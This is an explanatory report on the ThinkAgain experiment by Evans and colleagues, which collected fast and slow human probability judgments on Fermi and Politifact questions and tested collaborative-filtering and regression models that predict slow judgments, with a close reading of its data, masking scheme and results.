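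## The main data collection and what the judgments contained

Evans and his collaborators found the volunteers for the main experiment through social media and sent them to ThinkAgain. FHI advertised the tasks as games that anyone could start playing without signing up.

### One session in ThinkAgain

After choosing a task, a judge saw much the same screen as in the pilot and entered one of 20 possible probabilities. Each question had three periods instead of four, and the judge could revise the answer in each new period:

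| | Fermi | Politifact |
|---|---|---|
| Fast judgment | first 15 seconds | first 30 seconds |
| Medium judgment | 60 seconds more | 90 seconds more |
| Slow judgment | 180 seconds more | 360 seconds more |
| Longest possible total | 255 seconds | 480 seconds |

Suppose the question is whether the driving distance between London and Amsterdam is less than 371 miles. In the first 15 seconds, a judge has time to read it and perhaps enter 50%, which is the fast judgment. During the next minute, the judge might remember that the route crosses the Channel to France and runs through Belgium, and raise the answer to 60%. In the last three minutes, the judge has time to estimate each leg and add them up before settling on a final answer, which is the slow judgment.

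Judges didn't have to use all this time. Evans and colleagues note that a slow judgment on a very easy or very difficult question might take 30 seconds or less. They also define fast judgments as those that take roughly 30 seconds or less, so some judgments labeled slow may have been fast by that definition. They don't report how long judges took, though the paid workers in the pilot mostly stopped well before the limit.

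Judges were revising an existing answer, so leaving it unchanged took no effort. A judge who lost interest after 15 seconds would give a slow judgment identical to the fast one. The three probabilities would not distinguish this judge from one who thought for four minutes and found no reason to change the answer.

### The size of the data set

The first three rows of this table show the totals Evans and colleagues give for each task. The other rows follow from them, because each question a judge answered should have produced one judgment of each kind.

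| | Fermi | Politifact |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 18,577 | 7,974 |
| Judges | 619 | 594 |
| Questions | 2,379 | 1,769 |
| Slow judgments | about 6,190 | about 2,660 |
| Slow judgments per question | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Slow judgments per judge | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| Share of judge–question pairs with an answer | 0.42% | 0.25% |

The median judge answered five questions in each task. Evans and colleagues count more than 800 people altogether, so as many as 400 may have tried both tasks.

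They also report that judges answered an average of 12.9 Fermi questions or 6.4 political statements, which doesn't match these totals. Those averages would give about 35,000 judgments across the two tasks, but the totals in the table add up to 26,551, much closer to the 25,000 mentioned in the abstract. However, the totals imply an average of 4.5 political statements per judge, which is below the median of five. That is unusual when a few people answer far more questions than everyone else. The figures would be consistent if the averages and medians covered only about 480 of the Fermi judges and 415 of the Politifact judges. Evans and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, but a recount could settle it, because Ought published the human answers in its code repository. The data are sparse either way, since the higher averages would raise the share of pairs with an answer only to about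 0.54% and 0.36%.

Collaborative filtering predicts a person's rating of an item from other people's ratings and the person's own ratings of other items. Sparse data are a problem for it because it compares people who have rated the same things. GroupLens, a research project at the University of Minnesota, collected a well-known data set for this purpose from its film-rating website in 1997 and 1998. The data set contains 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users, or 6.3% of all possible ratings, which is 15 times the share for the Fermi task.

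The difference is even larger for pairs of people. The average user in the film data rated 106 films, and two such users choosing films at random would share six or seven. Two Fermi judges who each answered ten random questions would have about a 4% chance of sharing one or more. GroupLens also removed everyone who had rated fewer than 20 films, a rule that would have excluded most of ThinkAgain's judges.

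The data were sparse partly because there were so many questions. The pilot had only 500 questions per task and collected answers from about 11 people for each Fermi question. If the volunteers had answered the same 500 Fermi questions, each would have received about 12 slow judgments. Using 2,379 questions gave the models more wording to learn from but made the judges harder to compare.

If judgments are quick, researchers can have every person answer every question. In *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*, Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) had 376 people judge the same 1,200 general-knowledge claims over six sessions. The limit was 20 seconds per claim, so this took each person at most 6 hours and 40 minutes. At the 255 seconds ThinkAgain allowed for a Fermi question, it could have taken 85 hours.

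### Whether extra time changed the answers

Evans and colleagues plotted each slow judgment against the same judge's fast judgment of the same question. Fast judgments were often 50%, and judges became more confident in one direction or the other when they had more time. Judges who were confident from the start were less likely to change their answers.

Slow judgments were also more accurate on average, but the improvement was smaller than the team had hoped. FHI's summary of the project mentions the improvement without this qualification. Evans and colleagues graph the judges' errors but don't give averages. Their later results for the models imply a judge error of about 0.22 for slow Fermi judgments and 0.24 for slow political judgments, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%.

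The time limits may have contributed to this. In the pilot, the last limit on a Fermi question was 64 times as long as the first (320 seconds against 5). In the main experiment, it was only 17 times as long (255 against 15). For political statements, the ratio fell from 27 to 16. Five seconds is barely enough to read the question about Moscow and the clock, while fifteen may be enough to remember the city's population. With a later first judgment and an earlier last one, the two would differ less even if the volunteers thought as hard as the paid workers had. Evans and colleagues don't discuss this possibility. They concluded that the tasks didn't require enough thinking and research.

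As in the pilot, a model could mostly copy the confident fast judgments but learn little from those at 50%. Judgments in between would have been the most useful for the project. For example, a model might learn that when a particular judge enters 65% on a hunch, the hunch is usually right about geography but worthless about film budgets.

### Whether the judges differed

A model can learn to predict Alice in particular only if she differs consistently from other judges. Evans and colleagues expected some judges to be more accurate than others, and the judges' average errors on Fermi questions did vary widely.

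But chance alone produces a wide spread when each person answers only a few questions. In a group of equally skilled judges who are right 80% of the time and always give 80% to the side they favor, about a third will get their first five questions all right and have a judge error of 0.04. About a quarter will get at least two wrong and have an error of 0.28 or more, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

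Evans and colleagues used a split-half test on the Fermi data to separate skill from luck:

1. They left out judges with fewer than six judgments.
2. They split the remaining data into two random halves.
3. They ranked the judges by their error on one half and divided them into groups, from most to least accurate.
4. They calculated each group's error on the other half.

They repeated this with five random divisions to see how much the results varied. Luck in one half doesn't carry over to the other, so a top group that had only been lucky would have about average error on the other half, while a more skilled group would stay ahead.

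The test couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds of the judges were equally accurate. The results were similar when Evans and colleagues required more judgments from each judge. Any clear difference was therefore between the weakest third and the others, and it could have come from carelessness as much as from a lack of knowledge.

This doesn't show that the best two-thirds were equally skilled. For the judges with the shortest records, each half contained at most three questions. On three questions, a judge who is right 85% of the time has only a 48% chance of outscoring one who is right 70% of the time, and a 36% chance of tying. Ranking judges on so few answers puts many of them in the wrong group, which hides some of the real differences in skill.

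The test also measured only the judges' accuracy, while the models had to predict their answers. A judge who always answers 50% has an error of 0.25, and so does one who is always certain and is right three times out of four. The split-half test does not distinguish these two judges, but a model could easily learn to, and it would need to predict very different answers for each.

A related problem, according to Evans and colleagues, was that the answers contained little information. Many questions were so easy that judges answered with 95–100% confidence, and others were so hard that confidence stayed around 50–55%. They also write that slow judgments of true statements were generally between 60% and 100%, which leaves little room for judges to differ. But this range can't be typical of all the slow judgments, because the largest possible squared error within it is 0.16 and the average was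 about 0.22.

People also change as they practise. *The stability of syllogistic reasoning performance over time* (2022) describes an experiment in which 100 people solved syllogisms, arguments with two premises such as "All A are B; all B are C," in two sessions a week apart. They improved during the first session, though only on syllogisms that had a valid conclusion, and didn't improve further in the second. The median ThinkAgain judge answered only five questions, so many were probably still getting used to the task when they stopped. Ought had invited volunteers to find out whether their accuracy and calibration improved with practice. Improvement would be good for the volunteers, but it would make their early answers a worse guide to their later ones.

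More answers might not have revealed useful differences between judges. Riesterer, Brand and Ragni (2020), in *Uncovering the Data-Related Limits of Human Reasoning Research*, had complete data from 139 Mechanical Turk workers, who each chose one of nine responses to each of the 64 types of syllogism. The researchers tried to predict each worker's choices with two collaborative filtering methods. One relied on workers who had given similar answers to other syllogisms, and the other on which answers tended to occur together. Neither was significantly better than always predicting the most common answer, which was right 45% of the time.

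Riesterer and colleagues then simulated 256 reasoners who followed combinations of known strategies, and replaced a growing share of their answers with random ones. The accuracy of the two methods fell almost in proportion to this noise. The researchers compared these results with the real workers' results and estimated that close to half of the human data was effectively indistinguishable from noise. The workers may have been guessing that often, or they may have used more strategies than the data could reveal. The researchers lean toward the second explanation because the method based on answers that occur together did better on the human data than on the simulated data, which suggests that groups of people reasoned alike.

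With 1,200 answers per person, Stinson and colleagues did find individual differences they could use. They combined several people's probabilities to judge whether each claim was true, and the combined judgments were more accurate if they first corrected each person's probabilities for that person's biases and over- or underconfidence. This helped when they combined 3 to 50 answers per claim, but applying a single correction to the whole group did not help.

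Some of these differences may have come from the experiment itself. Stinson and colleagues randomly assigned people to different schemes of imaginary rewards, some of which favored overconfident answers. They were also trying to find the truth, and with a rough measure of each person's reliability, that is easier than predicting the person's next answer. Still, if 64 answers per person were not clearly enough for Riesterer and colleagues, ThinkAgain's ten or fewer were probably far too few to show how one judge differed from another.

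### Whether the questions differed

The differences between questions were clearer. Evans and colleagues found that judge error was near zero on many questions because most people were confidently right. It was near 0.25 on others, and higher still on some because the correct answer was counterintuitive. Some of this spread must also be due to chance, since there were so few judgments per question, and Evans and colleagues don't report a split-half test for questions. But the variation is probably real, because Evans had also found that the share of correct answers varied a lot between questions in the pilot, which had more than four times as many judges per question.

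When other judges have answered a question, a model can use their answers to estimate how hard it is. For a new question, the model has only the wording and some background facts. The question about London and Amsterdam is hard if the driving distance is close to 371 miles and easy if it is much longer or shorter, but the wording doesn't show which. Estimating its difficulty would require information about roughly how far apart the cities are and how well people tend to know this.

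Evans and colleagues had fewer than 2,500 questions for each task, too few for a model to learn how hard people find a question without first training on a large amount of other text. Generating more Fermi questions with Ought's script would not have solved this problem, because a model can learn little about that difficulty from questions without human answers.

Two team members, Ryan Carey and Tom McGrath, tried to predict slow judgments by hand from the judgments in the models' training data. They found this very difficult and did about as well as a simple model. Ought took this as some evidence that the algorithms hadn't missed any interesting pattern a person could easily notice.

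## Setting up the prediction problem and the models

Evans and colleagues wrote *h*(*q*, *u*, *t*) for the probability that judge *u* gives for question *q* at time *t*, where *t* is 0 for a fast judgment, 1 for a medium one and 2 for a slow one. Here *q* covers the question's wording and the background facts that come with it. A hat marks a model's prediction, so *ĥ*(*q*, *u*, 2) is the model's prediction of the slow judgment.

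The training set contains judgments of all three kinds, but the test set contains only slow ones. If *T* is the set of question–judge pairs in the test set and |*T*| is the number of pairs, the prediction error is

(1 / |*T*|) × Σ [*h*(*q*, *u*, 2) − *ĥ*(*q*, *u*, 2)]²

where the sum runs over every pair in *T*. Each pair counts equally, so a judge who answered fifty questions would typically affect the result about ten times as much as the median judge, who answered five.

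A small invented data set helps show what each model does. Three judges have answered three Fermi questions, and each cell gives their fast, medium and slow judgments in that order.

| Question | Ground truth | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow's population × clock angle < 15,000,000 | false | 0.40, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 |
| Weight of the quarters × area of Canada < 328,000,000 | true | 0.60, 0.70, **0.90** | 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 |
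| Weight of a blue whale < 50,000 kg | false | 0.45, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.50, 0.45, 0.40 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 |

Alice becomes quite sure of her answers when she has time, Bob adjusts his more cautiously, and Carol never changes hers. Suppose the test set includes Alice's slow judgment of the coin question, 0.90. The models have to predict it from some of the other numbers.

### Which answers the models could use

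Evans and colleagues drew the test set at random from all the data, so the same judges and questions could appear in both the training and test sets. To separate the two sets more clearly, they removed some judgments from the training set. For each slow judgment in the test set, they always removed the same judge's medium judgment of that question (Alice's 0.70 in the example), and they removed the fast judgment (her 0.60) with a probability of 80%.

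Removing the medium judgment makes sense because it could be nearly or exactly the same as the slow one. For Carol, a model could predict the slow judgment by copying the medium one.

Removing most of the fast judgments changed the problem more. For about four out of five test pairs, a model had to predict what Alice would conclude without any of her own answers to the question, using only her answers to other questions and other people's answers to this one. That is close to ordinary collaborative filtering and further from the project's original question.

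Evans's slides had described two uses for low-effort signals such as quick guesses. During training, they make up for the shortage of slow judgments. At test time, they make a hard prediction easier, because the person has already done some of the thinking. The split in the main experiment kept the first use and mostly gave up the second. This may have been deliberate, since Evans had named prediction without these signals at test time as a future direction, but the technical report doesn't explain the choice of 80%.

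The reported errors also average over test pairs with and without the judge's own fast judgment, so we can't tell how much that judgment helped. Separate errors for the two groups would have shown this.

Other people's answers were often missing too, because the average political statement had only about 1.5 judges. If half the statements had one judge and half had two, a third of all question–judge pairs would involve a statement that nobody else had judged. When the judge's own fast judgment was also missing, the only information about such a statement was its wording and background facts.

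### Hiding most of the slow judgments

Every judge who gave a fast judgment in ThinkAgain was also asked for a slow one, so the data didn't have the shortage of slow judgments that the project was meant to address. Evans and colleagues created a shortage by masking (hiding) most of the slow judgments in the training data, to imitate a data set in which they were too expensive to collect. They compare this to research on semi-supervised learning, where a model learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Researchers in that field often take a fully labelled data set and remove all but 5% of the labels.

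Ought trained the models with three levels of masking. The unmasked training set kept all its slow judgments. Light masking removed the medium and slow judgments from 60% of the question–judge pairs and only the slow judgment from another 30%, which left a slow judgment for 10% of the pairs. Heavy masking removed both from 90% of the pairs and only the slow judgment from 7%, which left a slow judgment for 3%.

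The approximate numbers of pairs below are upper limits because they are based on the full data, before the test pairs were removed.

| Judgments left | Fermi, light | Fermi, heavy | Politifact, light | Politifact, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast only | 3,700 | 5,600 | 1,600 | 2,400 |
| Fast and medium | 1,900 | 430 | 800 | 190 |
| Fast, medium and slow | 620 | 190 | 270 | 80 |

Under heavy masking, there were at most 190 slow judgments for the 619 Fermi judges and at most 80 for the 594 Politifact judges, so at least 69% of the Fermi judges and 86% of the Politifact judges had none.

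Masking represents a large saving in human time. At the Fermi task's time limits, a pair with all three judgments takes 255 seconds, while the average pair takes 57 seconds under light masking and about 26 under heavy masking. The time needed for one complete pair is therefore enough for about four and a half pairs under light masking or almost ten under heavy masking. The ratios for political statements are nearly the same.

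But the models trained on masked data didn't receive those extra pairs. They had the same questions and judges as before, with fewer answers. Comparing the masked and unmasked results therefore shows how much worse a model does when slow judgments are removed, but it doesn't test Ought's hope that a mixture of quick and slow judgments would be a better use of a fixed budget. A fairer comparison for the Fermi task would have compared the heavily masked data with about 640 complete pairs, which would have taken roughly the same human time to collect.

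Ought describes two ways for a model to use the remaining quick judgments. It can treat them as noisy labels, so that Alice's fast 0.60 substitutes for the slow judgment nobody collected. Or it can use them as a regularizer, which keeps a model from fitting chance patterns in a small data set. For example, a model might fit the few slow judgments closely but be penalized when its predictions are too far from the quick ones.

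### What the models had in common

Evans described the data as a three-dimensional array, with dimensions for questions, judges and times. Most of its cells are empty, and the task is to fill in some of them. An array like this is a tensor, and filling it in is called tensor completion. Standard collaborative filtering works on a two-dimensional table of people and items, so the team had to either flatten the array or use a model that could handle time.

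| Model | How it treats the judges | How it treats the three times |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Each judge becomes three people | Ignores their order |
| Matrix factorization | Each judge becomes three people | Ignores their order |
| Neural collaborative filtering | One person each | Predicts a sequence |
| Linear neural collaborative filtering | One person each | Predicts a straight line |
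| Hierarchical regression | Ignores who answered | Predicts a straight line |

As the technical report describes them, none of these models used the wording of the questions, even though the definition of the task includes it. In the pilot, the team had given one simple model the words of the question, converted into numbers by a program called Word2vec, and counts of features such as terms, quantities, and plus and minus signs. For the main experiment, Evans and colleagues also tried several language models but don't report their results. These models were hard to train on such a small data set without overfitting, which means fitting accidental details of the training data that don't recur elsewhere.

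The technical report doesn't give the models' settings either. Ought's repository contains the code, with notebooks that demonstrate the models. The formulas below are simple illustrations or general versions from the software and research the team built on, so the team's own versions may differ in detail.

### Nearest neighbours

Evans and colleagues flattened the data by treating each combination of a judge and a time as a separate person. The invented example then has nine people: fast Alice, medium Alice, slow Alice, and the same for Bob and Carol. The task is to predict slow Alice's answer to the coin question.

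The nearest-neighbour method first measures how similar slow Alice is to each of the others on the questions they have both answered. It then averages the neighbours' answers to the coin question, giving more weight to the more similar neighbours. The team used Surprise, a Python library for recommender systems. According to Surprise's *k-NN inspired algorithms*, the library uses up to 40 neighbours by default, and fewer if not enough are available.

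Slow Alice answered 0.10 to the Moscow question and 0.30 to the whale question. If her fast judgment of the coin question is missing, the most similar person who answered that question is slow Bob, who gave 0.30 and 0.40 on the other two. He answered 0.70 to the coin question, so a method that used only his answer would predict 0.70. The other five possible neighbours answered 0.50 or 0.60, and including them all lowers the prediction to a little over 0.60.

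Neither prediction is close to 0.90. A weighted average can't be higher than the highest answer in it, so this basic version of the method can't predict that Alice will be surer than everyone else, even though she was surer on both of the other questions.

Real judges also had few questions in common. For Bob to be useful, he and Alice must both have answered the coin question and at least one other. Among Fermi judges who each answered ten questions chosen at random, fewer than one pair in a thousand would share two or more. If the basic version finds no suitable neighbours, it returns the average of all the ratings in the training set, which here would include everyone's fast, medium and slow judgments of every question.

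When Alice's fast judgment of the coin question remains in the data, fast Alice becomes another possible neighbour. The method treats her like any other, although Ought most wanted to use a person's own first guess as evidence.

### Matrix factorization

The other standard method goes by the name SVD, after singular value decomposition, a technique for breaking a table of numbers into simpler parts. The version in Surprise learns these parts from whichever cells are filled in. With the symbols adapted to this task, the formula in Surprise's *Matrix Factorization-based algorithms* is

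*ĥ*(*q*, *u*, *t*) = *μ* + *b*(*u*, *t*) + *b*(*q*) + *x*(*q*) · *y*(*u*, *t*)

Here *μ* is the average of all the training judgments. The first *b* adjusts for the judge at a particular time, and the second adjusts for the question. The last term multiplies a list of numbers for the question by a list for the judge and time, entry by entry, and adds up the results.

With film ratings, the adjustment for a person accounts for how harsh or generous a critic is. It is less useful for probabilities. Slow Alice's two remaining answers average 0.20, but only because both statements were false. If the model used only simple averages, it would lower its prediction of her answer to the coin question to about 0.36, when it should be above 0.5.

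The last term can correct this. Suppose each list contains just one number, *μ* is 0.5, and both adjustments are zero. Let the question's number be 1 for the coins, −1 for Moscow and −0.5 for the whale, and let the number for slow Alice be 0.4. The formula then gives 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.10 for Moscow and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.30 for the whale, which match her answers. For the coins it gives 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.90, which matches the judgment to be predicted. The question's number describes which way people lean and how strongly, and the judge's number describes how far that judge goes in the same direction.

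The prediction is perfect because the invented answers follow this pattern exactly. With real answers, which don't, the model starts from random numbers and adjusts them to reduce the squared error. Surprise uses 100 numbers per list by default. With one list for every question and three for every judge, the Fermi task would need more than 420,000 numbers, over twenty times the number of judgments in the data set. To reduce overfitting, Surprise penalizes large values, which pulls predictions toward the overall average.

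Masking causes a further problem. If Alice has no slow judgments in the training set, the program treats slow Alice as an unknown person and sets her adjustment and her list to zero. The prediction is then the overall average plus the adjustment for the question. Under heavy masking, most judges are in this position, and they all get the same prediction for a given question, however many fast judgments they have given.

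Most of the remaining numbers also come from fast judgments. The heavily masked set has about 10 medium judgments and 3 slow ones for every 100 fast ones. Training gives each judgment equal weight, so the model's fit depends mostly on the fast judgments and hardly at all on the slow ones that determine its score.

### Neural collaborative filtering

He, Nie and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Collaborative Filtering*, proposed replacing the fixed multiplication in matrix factorization with a neural network. They argued that multiplying two lists is too rigid to describe how people and items interact, and that longer lists could lead to overfitting when data are sparse. One version of their model works as follows:

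1. It assigns a list of numbers, called an embedding, to each person and each item.
2. It joins the two lists into one.
3. It passes the result through several layers. Each layer multiplies its input by weights learned from the data, adds a constant, and replaces negative results with zero.
4. A final step turns the output into a prediction between 0 and 1.

Matrix factorization is a special case of a framework that He and colleagues developed for data that record only whether a person has interacted with an item, such as by clicking on it.

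Evans and colleagues adapted this approach so that the network takes one embedding for the judge and one for the question and returns a sequence of three judgments. In the example, it would combine Alice's embedding with the coin question's and predict her fast, medium and slow answers together. Alice now has a single embedding, so her fast judgments of other questions can improve it even if masking has removed all her slow ones. The team had expected the neural models to do well because these models learn about both judges and questions and keep the order of the judgments.

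The linear version requires each judge's answers to a question to change by equal steps:

*ĥ*(*q*, *u*, *t*) = *a*(*q*, *u*) + *b*(*q*, *u*) × *t*

The network has to find a starting point *a* and a slope *b* for each pair. Bob's answers to the coin question, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, fit a straight line exactly. Alice's 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90 don't, but the best line through them ends at about 0.88, so the line loses little accuracy. Using a line gives the model less to learn. Numbering the times 0, 1 and 2 treats the periods as equal steps, although the last one was much longer than the first.

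A later comparison suggests that a network's extra flexibility may not have helped much. *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* (2020) reports that a carefully configured model using simple multiplication largely outperformed the kind of network He and colleagues proposed. The team had good reason to try the newer method in 2018, but its success elsewhere was weaker evidence than it seemed.

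### Hierarchical Bayesian regression

The last of the models ignores who gave each answer. To predict a slow judgment, Evans and colleagues pooled all the judgments of the same question and fitted a linear regression to them. A simple version looks almost the same as the linear neural model:

*ĥ*(*q*, *u*, *t*) = *a*(*q*) + *b*(*q*) × *t*

The starting point and slope now depend only on the question, so the prediction is the same for Alice, Bob and Carol. The average judgment of the coin question, excluding Alice's answers, rises from 0.55 to 0.60 to 0.65, so the line through these points predicts 0.65 for her slow judgment. That is a reasonable estimate for a typical judge but too low for Alice.

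If Alice's fast judgment of 0.60 is kept in the data, the regression treats it as another answer at time 0, regardless of who gave it. An ordinary line through the points would then start slightly higher and rise less steeply, and the prediction would fall very slightly below 0.65. Alice leaned toward the right answer sooner than Bob did, but including her guess makes the model slightly less confident in that answer. A model that tracked who answered could use the same guess to predict that she would end up more confident than Bob.

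The model is hierarchical because it fits a separate line to each question but treats the lines as related. A question's line depends mostly on its own answers if it has many, and more on the general pattern if it has only one or two, so that a single odd answer doesn't produce an extreme prediction. The model is also Bayesian, meaning that it starts with a range of plausible lines and narrows that range as it takes in data.

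Fitting one line to all the questions would not have worked, because judgments of true and false statements move in opposite directions. Answers to the coin question rise and answers to the Moscow question fall, so a line through all of them would stay near 50%. *Chapter 17 (Normal) Hierarchical Models with Predictors*, from the statistics textbook Bayes Rules!, gives a similar case with 252 race results from a group of runners. A single line through all the results mixes fast and slow runners, so it is nearly flat and makes it look as if people barely slow down as they age.

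The regression has one advantage over the neural models: the team specified in advance that only answers to the same question matter, while a neural network has to learn this from the data.

### Reference predictors

Three simple predictors serve as baselines for these models. One always predicts 50%, so its error can't exceed 0.25. For Alice's answer to the coin question, its error would be 0.16.

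Unlike the ordinary models, the other two have access to the ground truth. Evans and colleagues included them to see how much knowing the truth would help a model predict people. "Clairvoyant" predicts that every judge will give the correct answer with full confidence. Its prediction for the coin question is 1, which gives a squared error of 0.01 for Alice but 0.16 for Carol, who stayed at 0.60. Because it always predicts the ground truth, its prediction error equals the judge error for the slow judgments in the test set.

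"Clairvoyant Mean" accounts for people's doubts by predicting the average response to true statements when a statement is true, and the average response to false statements when it is false. In the example, the coin question is the only true statement. With Alice's answer held out, the average slow judgment of it is 0.65, which gives a squared error of 0.0625 for Alice and 0.0025 for Carol. A model that also used how confident each judge tends to be could do better, so this predictor does not set an upper limit on performance.

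The technical report doesn't include a predictor that repeats each judge's own fast judgment, which would give an error of 0.09 for Alice and zero for Carol. The models couldn't use that judgment for most of the test pairs, but the team had it in the full data and could have calculated the error. This would have shown how much was left to predict after a person's quick guess.

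## What the models achieved

Each model's score is its prediction error on slow judgments missing from its training data, so lower is better. Evans and colleagues give these results for the five models and the three reference predictors:

| | Fermi, unmasked | Fermi, light masking | Fermi, heavy masking | Politifact, unmasked | Politifact, light masking | Politifact, heavy masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
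| Nearest neighbours | 0.115 | 0.125 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.130 | 0.133 |
| Matrix factorization | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| Linear neural collaborative filtering | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.131 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.129 |
| Hierarchical regression | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| Clairvoyant | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
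| Clairvoyant Mean | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.137 |

With all the slow judgments in the training data, hierarchical regression did best on both tasks. Compared with always answering 50%, it cut the error by 29% on Fermi questions and by 10% on political statements. Because the errors are squared, typical predictions improved by smaller percentages than these. A model that missed every Fermi judgment by 37 percentage points would score about 0.138, and one that missed by 31 points would score about 0.098. The equivalent change for political statements is from 37 points to 35.

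The gain on political statements was probably smaller partly because each one had few answers. If nobody else had judged a statement and the judge's own fast judgment was missing too, the regression could do little better than predict an overall average. If this was true of about a quarter of the test pairs and the model gained nothing on them, its gain on the rest would be nearly 14%.

Even under heavy masking, the best models kept most of their advantage. On Fermi questions, matrix factorization scored 0.112, 19% better than always answering 50%. On political statements, it tied with the regression at 0.127, a gain of 7%. This is the most encouraging result for learning from quick guesses. At most 190 slow Fermi judgments remained, covering no more than 8% of the questions, so the models probably got most of their information from the fast and medium judgments. A model trained only on the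 remaining slow judgments would have tested this directly, but the team doesn't report one.

When masking hid slow Alice's other judgments, the nearest neighbours score on Fermi questions went from 0.115 to 0.134, and the method lost almost all its advantage. Without those judgments, it cannot find people who resemble her.

### Predicting a typical judge

The hierarchical regression had the lowest or joint-lowest error of the five models in five of the six columns, even though it ignores who gave each answer. Evans and colleagues concluded that it was difficult to improve predictions by modelling questions and users, and took this as further evidence that the data set was a problem.

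The conclusion about judges seems right for these models. Matrix factorization learned separate numbers for each judge but did no better overall than a method that ignored differences between judges. This fits the team's earlier finding that it could not rule out that the best two-thirds of the judges were equally skilled.

The questions varied in a way that a model could use once somebody had answered them. The regression beats a fixed guess of 50% because it fits different lines to different questions. The table doesn't show whether the questions' wording would have helped, because none of the five models used it.

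For a project meant to predict Alice's judgments in particular, this is a limited success. On Romney's claim, the regression has to give Alice and Bob the same prediction. If it predicted 47.5%, halfway between her 25% and his 70%, it would miss each by 22.5 points.

The neural models did much worse than the team had expected. On Fermi questions, neural collaborative filtering scored 0.136 with all the slow judgments and 0.138 under heavy masking, which is no better than always answering 50%. The linear version scored 0.137 with all the slow judgments and 0.141 under either level of masking, which is worse than always answering 50%. The neural models did somewhat better on political statements, where the ordinary version gained 4–6% and the linear version 1–4%.

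Evans and colleagues attribute part of this failure to the difficulty of telling real differences between judges from noise. But matrix factorization also had to learn about individual judges from the same noisy answers, and it scored 0.102 on Fermi questions. They also say the linear neural model failed to learn which answers to fit its line to, whereas the team had built this into the regression. This explanation seems more convincing, since the neural model scored 0.137 and the regression scored 0.098.

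The design of the networks may also have been at fault. *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* recommends simple multiplication unless the data set is large or the lists of numbers are very short. One of its tests used a film data set with about a million ratings, more than fifty times the number of judgments in the Fermi data. For each user, the models ranked 100 random films and one the user had rated. Matrix factorization put the rated film in the top ten for 72.9% of users, compared with 70.9% for a neural network combined with multiplication. Ought's networks might therefore have trailed matrix factorization even on a cleaner and much larger data set.

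### How well the judges did

The Clairvoyant predictor's error is also the judge error for the slow judgments in the test set, which was 0.242 for political statements and 0.216 for Fermi questions. Always answering 50% would give an error of 0.25, so the volunteers did only slightly better than that on political statements, even with up to eight minutes and a search engine.

FHI announced that people gave better answers in both tasks when they had more time. On political statements, squared error can't have improved much unless the fast judgments were worse than answering 50% every time. That is possible, but many of the fast judgments were exactly 50%.

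Evans and colleagues don't report how much probability the judges gave to the correct answer, but a little algebra recovers the average from their table. Let *r* be the probability that a judge gives to the correct answer. If the statement is true, *r* is the number the judge entered, and if it is false, *r* is 1 minus that number. The judge error is the average of (1 − *r*)². The error of always predicting 50% is the average of (*r* − 0.5)², because it doesn't matter on which side of 50% the judge's answer falls. Expanding the first square gives

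(1 − *r*)² = 0.25 − (*r* − 0.5) + (*r* − 0.5)²

Averaging both sides and rearranging gives

average *r* = 0.75 + error of always predicting 50% − judge error

On average, the judges gave the correct answer a probability of about 64% on political statements (0.75 + 0.137 − 0.242 = 0.645) and 67% on Fermi questions (0.75 + 0.138 − 0.216 = 0.672).

The average probability they gave to the correct side is different from the share of questions they got right. Someone who always gives 65% to the correct side has the same average as someone who is always certain and right 65% of the time, even though the first person is never wrong. Their judge errors are about 0.12 and 0.35, respectively.

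The volunteers were between these extremes. If they had assigned exactly 64.5% to the correct answer on every political statement, their judge error would have been about 0.126. Their actual error was almost twice that because their answers were far more spread out. Always predicting 50% gives an error of 0.137, which corresponds to slow judgments about 37 points from 50%, such as 13% or 87%, and too many of these were on the wrong side.

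The same expansion shows how much overconfidence added to the error. If every slow judgment had been half as far from 50%, so that 90% became 70% and 10% became 30%, the average of *r* − 0.5 would halve and the average of its square would fall to a quarter. The judge error would fall from 0.242 to about 0.21 on political statements, and from 0.216 to about 0.20 on Fermi questions. So the slow political judgments contained some useful information, even though their squared error barely reflected it.

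The pilot's results for Fermi questions were better. Evans reports that 79% of the paid workers' slowest judgments were on the correct side of 50%, and most of those judgments were 0% or 100%. Their average probability for the correct answer was therefore probably well above the volunteers' 67%. The workers' extra minute, the 70% rule and any cheating may explain part of the difference.

### What it would help to know the truth

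Clairvoyant is always right about the facts, but it predicts people's judgments much less accurately than always answering 50% does. Clairvoyant Mean, which also uses the correct answers but allows for people's doubts and mistakes, has an error of 0.112 for political statements and 0.111 for Fermi questions. These errors are only 18% and 20% lower than those from always answering 50%.

Evans and colleagues took this as a sign that the ordinary models could be improved with a strong language and reasoning model that predicts the truth accurately. This is plausible for political statements, where Clairvoyant Mean's error was 9% lower than the best ordinary model's. On Fermi questions, however, the regression and matrix factorization had lower errors than Clairvoyant Mean, at 0.098 and 0.102.

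They could do this because other people's answers indicate how hard a question is as well as which way people lean. If the only true statements were one that everyone puts at 95% and one that everyone puts at 55%, Clairvoyant Mean would predict 75% for both and miss every judgment by 20 points, for an error of 0.04. The regression can use the first few answers to each statement to predict about 95% for one and 55% for the other. Knowing the correct answer also pushes the prediction in the wrong direction when a question is counterintuitive and most people are confidently wrong.

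Clairvoyant Mean's error on Fermi questions could have been slightly lower. The same algebra as before gives an error of about 0.108 for predicting that every judge assigns a probability of 67.2% to the correct answer. The team may have taken its averages from the training data, so they may not have fitted the test set exactly. An error of 0.108 is still higher than the regression's 0.098.

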